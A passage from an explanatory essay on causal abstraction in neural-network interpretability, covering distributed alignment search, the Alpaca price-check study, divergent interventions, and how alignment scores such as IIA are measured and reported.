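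6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure the IIA.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula. Let *b* and *s* be the layer's activations on the base and the source, let R be the rotation, and let P be the operation that keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero. The new activations are

R⁻¹( R*b* − P(R*b*) + P(R*s*) )

DAS training changes only the researcher's description of the network, not its weights. In the 2021 work that introduced the IIA formula, by contrast, a training step raised the score by changing what the network computed. Some coordinates may belong to no variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as holding activity that does not affect the network's behaviour.

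Distributed alignment search (DAS) doesn't directly check how the coordinates' values translate into values of the high-level variable. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out, researchers who use DAS treat a rotation that predicts the outputs well as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Results on pairs of pairs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied DAS to judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. This time they trained the network instead of building it by hand. It had three hidden layers. Each object was a list of random numbers, so the network couldn't solve the task by memorising particular objects. It answered perfectly, even for objects that weren't in its training data.

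They compared DAS with two alignments that used ordinary units. One came from a search through groups of neighbouring units. The other replaced the rotation that DAS had learned with the closest arrangement in which every coordinate is a single unit. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer.

| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of units | Closest unit-based alignment |
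|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The comparison is less decisive than it appears. Each unit in a layer of 16 can belong to the first variable's group, the second's or neither, which makes about 43 million possible assignments. The search covered only groups of neighbouring units, even though the order of units within a layer has no significance. It could have missed a better unit-based alignment, although the gap between 73 and 100 per cent makes a perfect one seem unlikely. The DAS scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

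The score for storing both relations never exceeded 67 per cent in the second hidden layer and was close to chance in the third. This would make sense if the network, like the hand-built one, had begun to combine the two relations by the second layer.

The researchers also tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair is equal" hold the relation itself or just the two objects, leaving later layers to compare them. They kept the learned rotation fixed and trained another one inside those coordinates to look for the identity of the first object. The score stayed at about 50 per cent, so they found no sign of the object there and concluded that the network had computed the relation.

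The same test gave a different result for BERT on a task about pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that stores whether the first word implies the second. But the coordinates for that relation split almost perfectly into two sets, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The coordinates stored the two words, and the relation between them existed only in the researchers' rule for reading the coordinates. The same was true of the final answer when the whole first layer of the hand-built network stood for it. A perfect score therefore doesn't end the search for parts, because the coordinates may have further structure.

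### The Alpaca study

Until 2023, researchers had applied causal abstraction only to small models trained for a single task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it the price. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

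Alpaca's activations at each word or symbol form a list of 4,096 numbers, so the rotation has nearly 17 million entries to learn. The researchers also had to decide how many coordinates to give each variable, and trying every possibility would have taken too long, so their version, Boundless DAS, learns that number along with the rotation. In the alignments it found, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

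They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The last column gives roughly what a random rotation achieves.

| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Both boundaries | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 70% | 60% |
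| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single item | 72% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the problem by checking the price against each limit. The two boundary algorithms scored clearly higher than the other two. The two-check version did not score higher than the one-check version, but the two are compatible, because the one-check algorithm leaves the comparison with the upper limit to its final step. The high scores were concentrated shortly after the price, around the tenth of 32 layers, and appeared again at the last position before the answer. The researchers inferred that Alpaca works out the checks at the first position and copies the results to the second.

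A rotation has so many adjustable numbers that it might fit the examples without capturing anything general. Wu and colleagues tested this by learning a rotation with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 and applying it to prompts with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 94 per cent on the original limits and 95 per cent on the new ones, as would be expected if the coordinates record whether the price passed a check, whatever the amounts. An alignment for both boundaries also held when the researchers put irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

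They ran the same search on an untrained network with random weights, and it scored up to 69 per cent, about as good as always giving the most common answer. Those alignments fell to zero on the transfer tests. A high score can come from directions that play no such role in the network's normal work, so the transfer tests are better evidence for the Alpaca result than the 90 per cent score.

### Is a direction a part?

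Each new coordinate measures how far the activations lie along one direction in activation space. Interpretability researchers talk about such directions much as biologists talk about cells, as things they can find, remove and assign a function to.

A direction meets the experimental criteria for being a component. In the shopping example, ordering gift wrapping changes the first coordinate, and setting that coordinate changes the charge. The matched experiments also work, because the experimenter can use only the values 0 and 1, which occur in ordinary orders.

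The network itself also computes with directions. A unit responds to a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, which measures position along a direction. In language models, units called MLP neurons add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, note that each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so it writes along a direction. The stream's individual numbers have no special status compared with other directions. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and get nearly the same network.

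But a direction has no boundary of its own. A biologist can remove a retinal cell and leave its neighbours in place, whereas the directions for gift wrapping and express delivery use the same two units, so damage to either unit affects both. If someone sets unit 1 to zero while the network processes an order with gift wrapping only, both *g* and *e* become one half, and the network charges 4.

There are also too many directions. Even in a layer of two units, one can turn the axes by any angle, and nearly every direction passes mutual manipulability because it mixes *g* and *e* in some proportion. A list of all the relevant parts would be endless and would count the same activity repeatedly. The interchange test shortens the list because only one pair of axes separates the two options. But the test requires someone to first propose an algorithm that stores the options separately, whereas units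 can be told apart without an algorithm.

This advantage depends on what the network does to its units. In the shopping network, we could rebuild the hidden layer so that one unit holds *g* and the other *e*, change the output weights to match, and get the same charges. The original units are therefore no more natural than the rotated ones. If we added ReLU, the network would treat the units differently from other directions, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. With express delivery only, ReLU would change unit 1 from −0.71 to 0 and the coordinate for gift wrapping from 0 to 0.5.

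Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, judge a division into parts by its purpose, so they would resist demanding a single correct list of parts. On their view, we can use directions to predict the effect of a swap and units to predict the effect of damage. This is sensible advice for an experimenter, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which components make up the mechanism, because it allows two complete lists that share no parts.

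Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2007 proposal that the vehicle of a representation, the thing in the system that carries the content, may be abstract. It could be a set of points in the space of states that a group of units can occupy, rather than a unit or a set of units. In the shopping network, the vehicle for "the customer ordered gift wrapping" would be the two points (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41).

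A set of possible states is not a part in Craver's sense, so it seems better to treat the group of units as the part and its position along a direction as one of its properties, much as temperature is a property of the air in a balloon. Under Craver's norm, a mechanistic explanation should describe components and their properties, so on this reading it can include directions. The drawback is that decomposition into operations is finer than their localisation in parts. In Alpaca, the operations are two separate checks, but the part that performs them both is a whole layer at a certain position in the text.

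### Cleaner units than expected

All this assumes that single units mix unrelated values, which most interpretability researchers believed for years. For example, one unit in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts to store than units, so they store unrelated concepts in the same units. Several studies from 2026 dispute this for MLP neurons in language models.

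In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job.

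Part of the improvement comes from looking at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of one of the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

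Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether weak activations, which are hard to describe, matter. In a model that sends each word through a few specialised blocks, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks to zero, and prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also report that some neurons have several unrelated functions. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to untangle activations.

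If most neurons have one job, localisation looks much more promising. Researchers needed rotations because the groups of units for different variables overlapped. With single-purpose neurons, they could often identify the groups directly. Unlike a direction, each group would have definite members, even if it were large and scattered. The groups might be large, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly stand for related concepts.

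The number of parts is a separate problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. With that many neurons, researchers might name every component and still not know how the model works. They would still need an algorithm with far fewer variables, and a test of whether the neurons carry it out.

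Clean neurons also wouldn't make the residual stream clean. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to compress information in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because compressing everywhere would create too much interference. The Alpaca study looked for its price checks in the stream, so it would probably have needed a rotation even if the neurons were clean. A researcher who repeated the study today could also look for the neurons that write each check into the stream and those that read it. That would connect the direction, which has no definite boundaries, to units that do.

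## Which interventions the test allows

A claim of causal abstraction is relative to a set of interventions, whether the network's parts are units or directions. The exact-transformation equation must hold for every intervention in the set, so the same network and algorithm can match under one set and fail under a larger one. A small set can miss errors in the claimed match, but adding interventions can put the network in states that have nothing to do with how it normally works.

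### Any value, or only values that occur

The largest set contains every hard intervention, so an experimenter may fix any unit at any number. Lorenz and Tull give a reason to allow all of them, which is that together they are enough to identify an entire causal model. The smallest useful set contains only interventions that fix units at values the network produces on some input, as an ordinary interchange intervention does.

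Values reached through repeated swaps fall between the two. The experimenter swaps a value from one run into a second, records what a later component does in that second run, and inserts the result into a third. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls an abstraction "input-restricted" if it covers only values that come from inputs or from earlier swaps of this kind, and notes that researchers typically use this weaker notion.

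Whether the alignment for the pair-equality network works depends on which interventions the test allows. It works only because the rule for B1 leaves out the state in which units 1 and 2 are both 1, which no input produces. The table shows what the network does when an experimenter sets the units by hand, and which value of B1 (1 for an equal first pair, 0 for an unequal one) would predict that behavior.

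| Units 1 and 2 | Answer if the second pair is equal | Answer if it is unequal | Value of B1 that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | same | different | 1 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | different | same | 0 |
| 1, 1 | different | same | 0 |
| 0.004, 0 | different | different | none |
| 300, 0 | different | different | none |

A rule that treats the pair as equal whenever the two units are equal gives the wrong prediction for 1, 1 on all 16 inputs. Treating the pair as equal only if both units are 0 would fix this case, but no rule can fix the last two rows. Changing B2 always changes the algorithm's answer, whereas in those rows the network outputs "different" whether or not the second pair is equal. If the test allows every hard intervention, the three-step algorithm isn't an abstraction of the network.

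In their general paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues avoid such cases by translating only values that occur in actual runs, so the test excludes interventions that insert any other value. The larger version of the network has 81 possible inputs. Most of its half a million permitted interventions are double swaps, which take the first pair's value from one input and the second pair's value from another (81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441).

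This restriction seems reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour. Nothing in the network's normal operation sets unit 1 to 300, so an explanation of how it compares pairs doesn't have to cover that case. But the restriction makes the result depend on which inputs the researcher considers, and some sets of inputs are too uniform to reveal a mistake.

### Two inputs that always agree

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a causal model whose two inputs, each 0 or 1, always have the same value. The model copies the first input to an intermediate variable and then copies that variable to the output. The second input has no effect on the output.

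In the proposed algorithm, an input determines an intermediate value, which determines the output. The natural alignment matches the algorithm's input with the model's first input, but the post matches it with the second and leaves the rest of the alignment correct.

This alignment still passes. Suppose both inputs are 0 and the experimenter sets the intermediate variable to 1. The model outputs 1, so the translated values are 0 for the input, 1 for the intermediate variable and 1 for the output. The algorithm gives the same three values when its input is 0 and its intermediate variable is fixed at 1. The other cases work the same way. So the model perfectly matches a description in which the second input drives the output.

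Changing only the second input from 1 to 0, with the first held at 1, exposes the mistake. The algorithm predicts 0, but the model still outputs 1. Mutual manipulability requires this bottom-up experiment, and it does not count the second input as relevant because changing that input leaves the model's output the same.

Mutual manipulability finds the error here only because it permits an input, 1 and 0, that the puzzle rules out. Causal abstraction would find the error too if that input were in the input set. It would also find the error if setting the algorithm's input had to mean setting only the model's second input, but the post's version of the test intervenes only on intermediate variables.

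A commenter replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. If an algorithm matches a model on a finite list of inputs, one can always invent another model that behaves identically on that list but differently on one further input. The post's author agreed and found it unsurprising that a match guarantees nothing about new inputs. The author's objection was that the match misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs it covers.

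Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs. Trained networks often rely on mechanisms that work for almost all the inputs they receive but fail on specially constructed ones, and we may still want to explain the typical case. On this view, the explanation should state its condition, here that the two inputs are equal. The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the second input a good explanation of the output.

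Both views seem right because they concern different claims. The rules "read the first input" and "read the second input" give the same output on the two permitted inputs, so no test confined to those inputs could favour one rule over the other. The test shows that the output depends on the value the first and second inputs share, but it does not establish that the second input is the source.

Real data can have the same problem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes an auditor who examines networks that classify images of handwritten digits, but who sees only images in which the ink is red exactly when the digit is large. On these images, a network gets the same result whether it reads the digit's shape or its colour. The intended algorithm, which reads the shape, mispredicted the results of 52 per cent of a family of interventions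 that are easy to carry out. The paper also proves that more images of the same kind would not help. For any algorithm the auditor reports, some network that fits all the observations will behave differently on at least 36 per cent of those interventions. The auditor has to edit an image so that colour and shape disagree, which is equivalent to changing the second input alone.

### States the network never enters

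Separating things that normally go together can also mislead, because it may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and argue that ordinary intervention methods routinely produce them.

Grant and colleagues' simplest argument is geometric. Suppose a layer has two units, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. One input produces the point (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that swapping single coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring values is itself a natural state. A convex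 region meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Units 1 and 2 of the pair-equality network break this condition. Together they can hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), but never (1, 1) on an ordinary input. If the base's first pair is 0, 1 and the source's is 1, 0, swapping unit 1 alone produces (1, 1). Unit 7 then rises to 2, which it never does on an ordinary input, and a repeated swap could carry that 2 into another run. Swapping units 1 and 2 together avoids the problem, because each pair's group of units has three natural states and all nine combinations of the two groups' states occur on some input.

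Swapping a variable's value between inputs can produce a combination that no single input could. In the Alpaca study, one hypothesised variable recorded whether a price was above the lower limit and another whether it was below the upper limit. No price fails both checks. But if the base price is too high and the source price is too low, replacing the base's result on the first check with the source's makes both checks fail.

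Grant and colleagues examined how common divergence is in practice for three methods: distributed alignment search (DAS), reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

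That doesn't show the methods' conclusions were wrong. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to many claims if later layers don't respond to it. For example, a later layer might respond only to a number's sign. A swap could then pair a small positive value with other activations that normally accompany a large one, and the output would not change. The state with units 1 and 2 both at 1 is harmless to the answer in the same way.

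A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context but affects the output after the intervention. In one of the paper's examples, a unit is inactive for every natural member of two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B example activates the unit, which by itself changes the answer to A. The experimenter sees the expected answer, but the network produced it through a pathway it never uses for natural members of A.

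Other changes are dormant, meaning they have no visible effect in one context but alter the behaviour in another. In another constructed example, the network normally chooses a third class only when a context signal exceeds 1. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough, so tests that use only a weak signal would not detect the problem.

Whether a divergence undermines a claim depends on what the claim is about. A change that later layers cancel out doesn't undermine a claim about the network's answer, but it does undermine one about what the layers in between do. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence that affects later layers and repeating interventions in different contexts.

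They also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they averaged natural activations that had the variable values the swap was meant to produce, and penalised the swapped activation's distance from that average. On a small artificial task, training with the penalty alone instead of the usual objective cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Across 30 training runs, alignments with more divergence also scored lower on a related task they hadn't been trained on. But the paper warns that a hidden pathway could remain even after divergence is reduced.

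### Real values in new combinations

Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which keeps a part's activity close to normal, was meant to prevent mistakes like these. It clearly rules out some interventions, such as the patching experiments Grant and colleagues mention that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. This resembles driving the worm's neuron until it dies. Interchange interventions look much safer because every inserted value comes from a real run.

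Whether swaps satisfy the condition depends on what counts as the part. When a swap sets units 1 and 2 both to 1, each unit takes a value it also takes on ordinary inputs, so the condition holds for each separately. If the part is the pair of units, the condition fails, because the two are never both 1 on ordinary inputs. Craver and colleagues' examples concern one part at a time, so they don't settle the question. Geiger and colleagues' rule effectively applies the condition to groups. It requires the values within a group to have occurred together but lets the experimenter combine groups freely.

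Another of Grant and colleagues' examples shows that matching each unit is not enough. A layer has four units, and the output is

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

The network's decision depends on whether *y* is positive. On every natural input, the first two units are equal, so they cancel and only the other two affect *y*. For example, a base input with activations 1, 1, 1, 1 gives an output of 1, and a source input with activations 3, 3, −1, −1 gives −1. Replacing only the second unit's value in the base with its value in the source gives 1, 3, 1, 1, which changes the output to −1, the same as the source's.

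The swap in the other direction also gives the source's output, so aligning the decision with the second unit gives an IIA of 100 per cent on these two inputs. The unit also passes the matched experiments, using only the values 1 and 3, which both occur naturally. Yet in natural decisions the contributions of the first two units always cancel exactly. Grant and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, so the example shows only what the condition permits.

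Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the problem by planting hidden pathways in four real language models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. The test prompts, such as "The king from Paris said that", required the model to choose between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on all of these prompts, so the models behaved as before. But an intervention could activate the pathways, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

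Distance from natural activations was a poor warning that an intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen measured how often a warning score ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, where 50 per cent is chance. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored 21 to 46 per cent, which means that successes through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to the natural activations than genuine ones did.

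Examining later layers worked better. This test reruns the model with each later neuron held within the range it has on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and calculates how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes 82 to 100 per cent of the time by the same measure. When one version spread the pathway's effect over 128 neurons, each within its natural range, only the combination was unusual, and the score fell to between 39 and 70 per cent on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models, but no version of the test was reliable.

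Patching is supposed to measure the effect of one component, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measurement contains hidden interaction effects. According to Liu and Chen's summary, the paper shows that these effects grow with the distance between the old and new activations. Part of the effect attributed to one component may therefore come from its interaction with others.

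It makes more sense to allow new combinations of values, and then check whether later parts of the network respond as usual, than to require the whole state of the network to be one that occurs naturally. That stricter matching condition would exclude the four-unit example, but it would also exclude the experiment that solves the two-inputs puzzle, since changing the second input alone produces a combination that never occurs naturally. If two variables always vary together, only an unnatural combination can show which of them matters.

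Such checks give mostly reassuring results in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one task, matching a verb to its subject, but only when they excluded from the search the directions that normally carry the answer. These figures include only cases where single neurons leave their range, so they could miss a pathway like the one spread over 128 neurons.

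## How approximate abstraction is scored

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention a test allows, so researchers need to measure how close the match is. Several measures exist, and they can give very different numbers for the same network and algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues compare a model that adds two whole numbers with a cruder one that rounds both numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 + 25, the first model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the cruder one gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two differ by 10 when the last digits add up to at least 10, which is true of 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and otherwise agree. The average error is therefore 4.5, but one could also score the cruder model by how often it is right (55 per cent) or by its largest error (10).

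### Averages and worst cases

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, begin with a distance D between two sets of high-level values, which the researcher chooses to suit the application. They then look for the largest disagreement:

worst-case distance = max over u and i of D( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, ω(i)) )

Here u is an input to the low-level model, u′ is its translation, and i is any permitted intervention. The distance compares the two sides of the exact-transformation equation. If the inputs can be translated in several ways, the definition uses the one that gives the smallest result. A distance of 0 means the abstraction is exact.

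When some inputs are more common than others, one can average over them:

expected distance = max over i of Σ_u P(u) D( τ(Run(L, u, i)), Run(H, u′, ω(i)) )

This measure still uses the worst intervention, which can be too strict because a single high-level intervention may correspond to many low-level ones, some of them absurd. For example, one could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over the low-level interventions corresponding to each high-level one, weighted by how likely each is. Another version replaces the average distance with the probability that the distance is at least some amount β, which separates how often a model is wrong from how badly. In the addition example, the probability of an error of at least 10 is 45 per cent, and the probability of an error above 10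 is zero.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing D at all. The researcher would have to decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether those variables are any good. Someone who does know what the model is for could just test it on that task. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. Imagine that a fair coin decides whether we draw an outcome from the high-level model or from the translated low-level one. The divergence is the number of bits of information that the outcome gives us about the coin. Their error is the square root of this quantity, in the worst case:

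error = max over S and x of √JSD( H with S set to x, τ(L with the matching intervention) )

S can be any set of high-level variables, and x any values for them. If several low-level interventions match a high-level one, the researcher specifies how likely each is. The error is 0 if the two models are indistinguishable and 1 if, under some intervention, you can always tell from the outcome which model produced it.

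The main advantage of this measure is that when someone simplifies a model in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, lacks this property. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a model in which two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. The first step removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 when both machines are on their highest setting, but the total error is 1.52. With Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

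Interpretability researchers often reduce a network to a smaller circuit and then explain the circuit with an algorithm. If both steps are tested on the same set of swaps and each fails on 5 per cent of them, the algorithm fails to match the network on at most 10 per cent. This limit doesn't hold if the two steps are tested on different swaps.

Geiger and colleagues treat all such measures as versions of one formula:

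score = 𝕊 over i drawn from P of Sim( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) )

The researcher chooses how to compare two outcomes (Sim), how often to sample each intervention (P), and how to summarise the results (𝕊), for example by their average or their maximum. IIA is the case where Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, P covers interchange interventions, and 𝕊 is the average.

To see how much the summary matters, suppose a network for the pair-equality task gives each of its 16 inputs different activations, and exactly one of the 256 swaps fails. Counting a failure as a distance of 1, the measures give:

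| Measure | Base inputs | Source inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | averaged | averaged | 99.6% correct |
| Expected distance | averaged | worst | error of 0.06 |
| Rischel and Weichwald's error | worst | averaged over the eight that give the variable the required value | error of 0.26 |
| Worst-case distance | worst | worst | error of 1, the maximum |

Worst-case error is the right measure for a claim that something never happens. But it is of little use for comparing hypotheses about a large trained network, because almost every hypothesis fails on some swap and so gets the maximum error. A random sample of swaps also can't show that the worst case is good, because it may miss the one swap that fails. These are good practical reasons to report averages, but an average depends heavily on which swaps go into it.

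### The choice of pairs

For B1 in the pair-equality network, the table shows how the results depend on what the experimenter swaps, with separate scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not.

| What is swapped | All swaps | Answer should change | Answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| The whole first layer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unit 1 | 69% | 50% | 88% |
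| Units 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unit 1 looks better than chance overall, but on the swaps that should change the answer, it does no better than replacing the whole layer. Its advantage comes from the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, and on those it does worse than leaving the network alone.

The ranking depends on what share of the swaps should change the answer. If only a tenth should, unit 1 scores 84 per cent and leaving the network untouched scores 90. If all of them should, unit 1 scores 50 per cent and leaving the network untouched scores zero. An IIA therefore means little without the score for an untouched network on the same pairs. Researchers should also report the scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't separately, and include the score for swapping everything at the chosen place. If the method searches for an alignment, they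 need to run the same search on a network that can't contain the variable, as Wu and colleagues did with a randomly weighted network alongside Alpaca.

The score also depends on the size of the intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports tests of simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. The simplified and original networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when the experimenter swapped each of those units with a probability of one in ten, but only 69 per cent of the time when the probability was one in two.

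### Scores on a shared benchmark

Until recently each research group chose its own tasks and input pairs, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the base and source inputs in advance and keeps some private for testing. One half of the benchmark scores circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are supposed to account for a behaviour, and compares them with randomly chosen circuits. The other half scores alignments with a proposed algorithm, usually by IIA.

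The benchmark includes these hypotheses:

- For multiple-choice questions, the model finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter.
- For two-digit addition, the model works out whether the last digits produce a carry.
- For facts about cities, the model stores a city's country, continent and language separately.

For each hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of describing a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation. Other methods select from the original coordinates or from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest method replaces the whole activation vector. The results below are for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The first number is the average IIA over all layers, and the number in brackets is the IIA for the best layer.

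| Variable | DAS | Selected coordinates | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

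DAS scores highest, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its features from the algorithm's predictions. The autoencoder features do no better than the original coordinates. For the answer's letter variable, replacing the whole vector scores 100 per cent at the best layer, so a perfect score there is no evidence for a more specific alignment. The averages and the scores for the other variables are more informative.

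For the city questions, Mueller and colleagues made sure that half of the swaps should change the answer, so replacing the whole vector scores only about 50 per cent. In the addition task, half of the pairs are random, and swapping the carry should change the result in about half of those. It should change the result in all of the other pairs, such as a base of 17 + 75 and a source of 11 + 71, where 92 should become 82. An untouched network would therefore score about 25 per cent, not 50. On the smaller model Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31 per cent for the carry and replacing the whole vector averaged 29, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

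The benchmark also leaves out every pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly. Gemma-2 gets only 65 per cent of the additions right, so its score does not measure how it handles the ones it gets wrong.

In a competition later in 2025, adding non-linear functions to the training of DAS raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent, but the score for the carry did not improve (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because a flexible enough method might learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

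### How precise a score is

A score from a sample of swaps also has a margin of error. The benchmark's multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in each test set. If 50 independent swaps all succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 93 per cent.

In practice people often stop sampling when the score looks good, and the usual intervals don't allow for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends intervals that remain valid however often one looks. The simplest kind divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all possible stopping points. After n swaps its margin is

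√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 5,000 swaps, this gives 4.6 percentage points in either direction, compared with 1.9 for an interval that allows only one look.

A more efficient kind of interval relies on imaginary bets. For every possible value of the true score, a gambler starts with one unit and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. A gambler betting against the true value is unlikely ever to multiply the stake by 20, so the researcher rules out any value whose gambler does. These intervals shrink quickly when the results vary little. For the simplified digit network that agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time, 64 swaps were enough to establish agreement of at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simpler interval.

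This difference can also decide which of two explanations looks better. Two simplified networks tested on the same swaps had scores 3.3 points apart. The simpler method's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to separate them, but the betting method's margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.

Researchers looking for failures can test suspicious swaps more often, as long as they correct for it. If they test one kind of swap five times as often as planned, each of those results counts a fifth as much. They also need to correct for reporting only the best of 32 layers, because the highest of 32 scores is more likely to be high by chance. With a standard correction, keeping the margin of error at two points requires about 8,900 swaps per layer instead of 4,600.

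None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. Even with a narrow interval, unit 1's score of 69 per cent would still count all the swaps that should leave the output unchanged, which a unit with no effect would also get right.

### Outputs and intermediate steps

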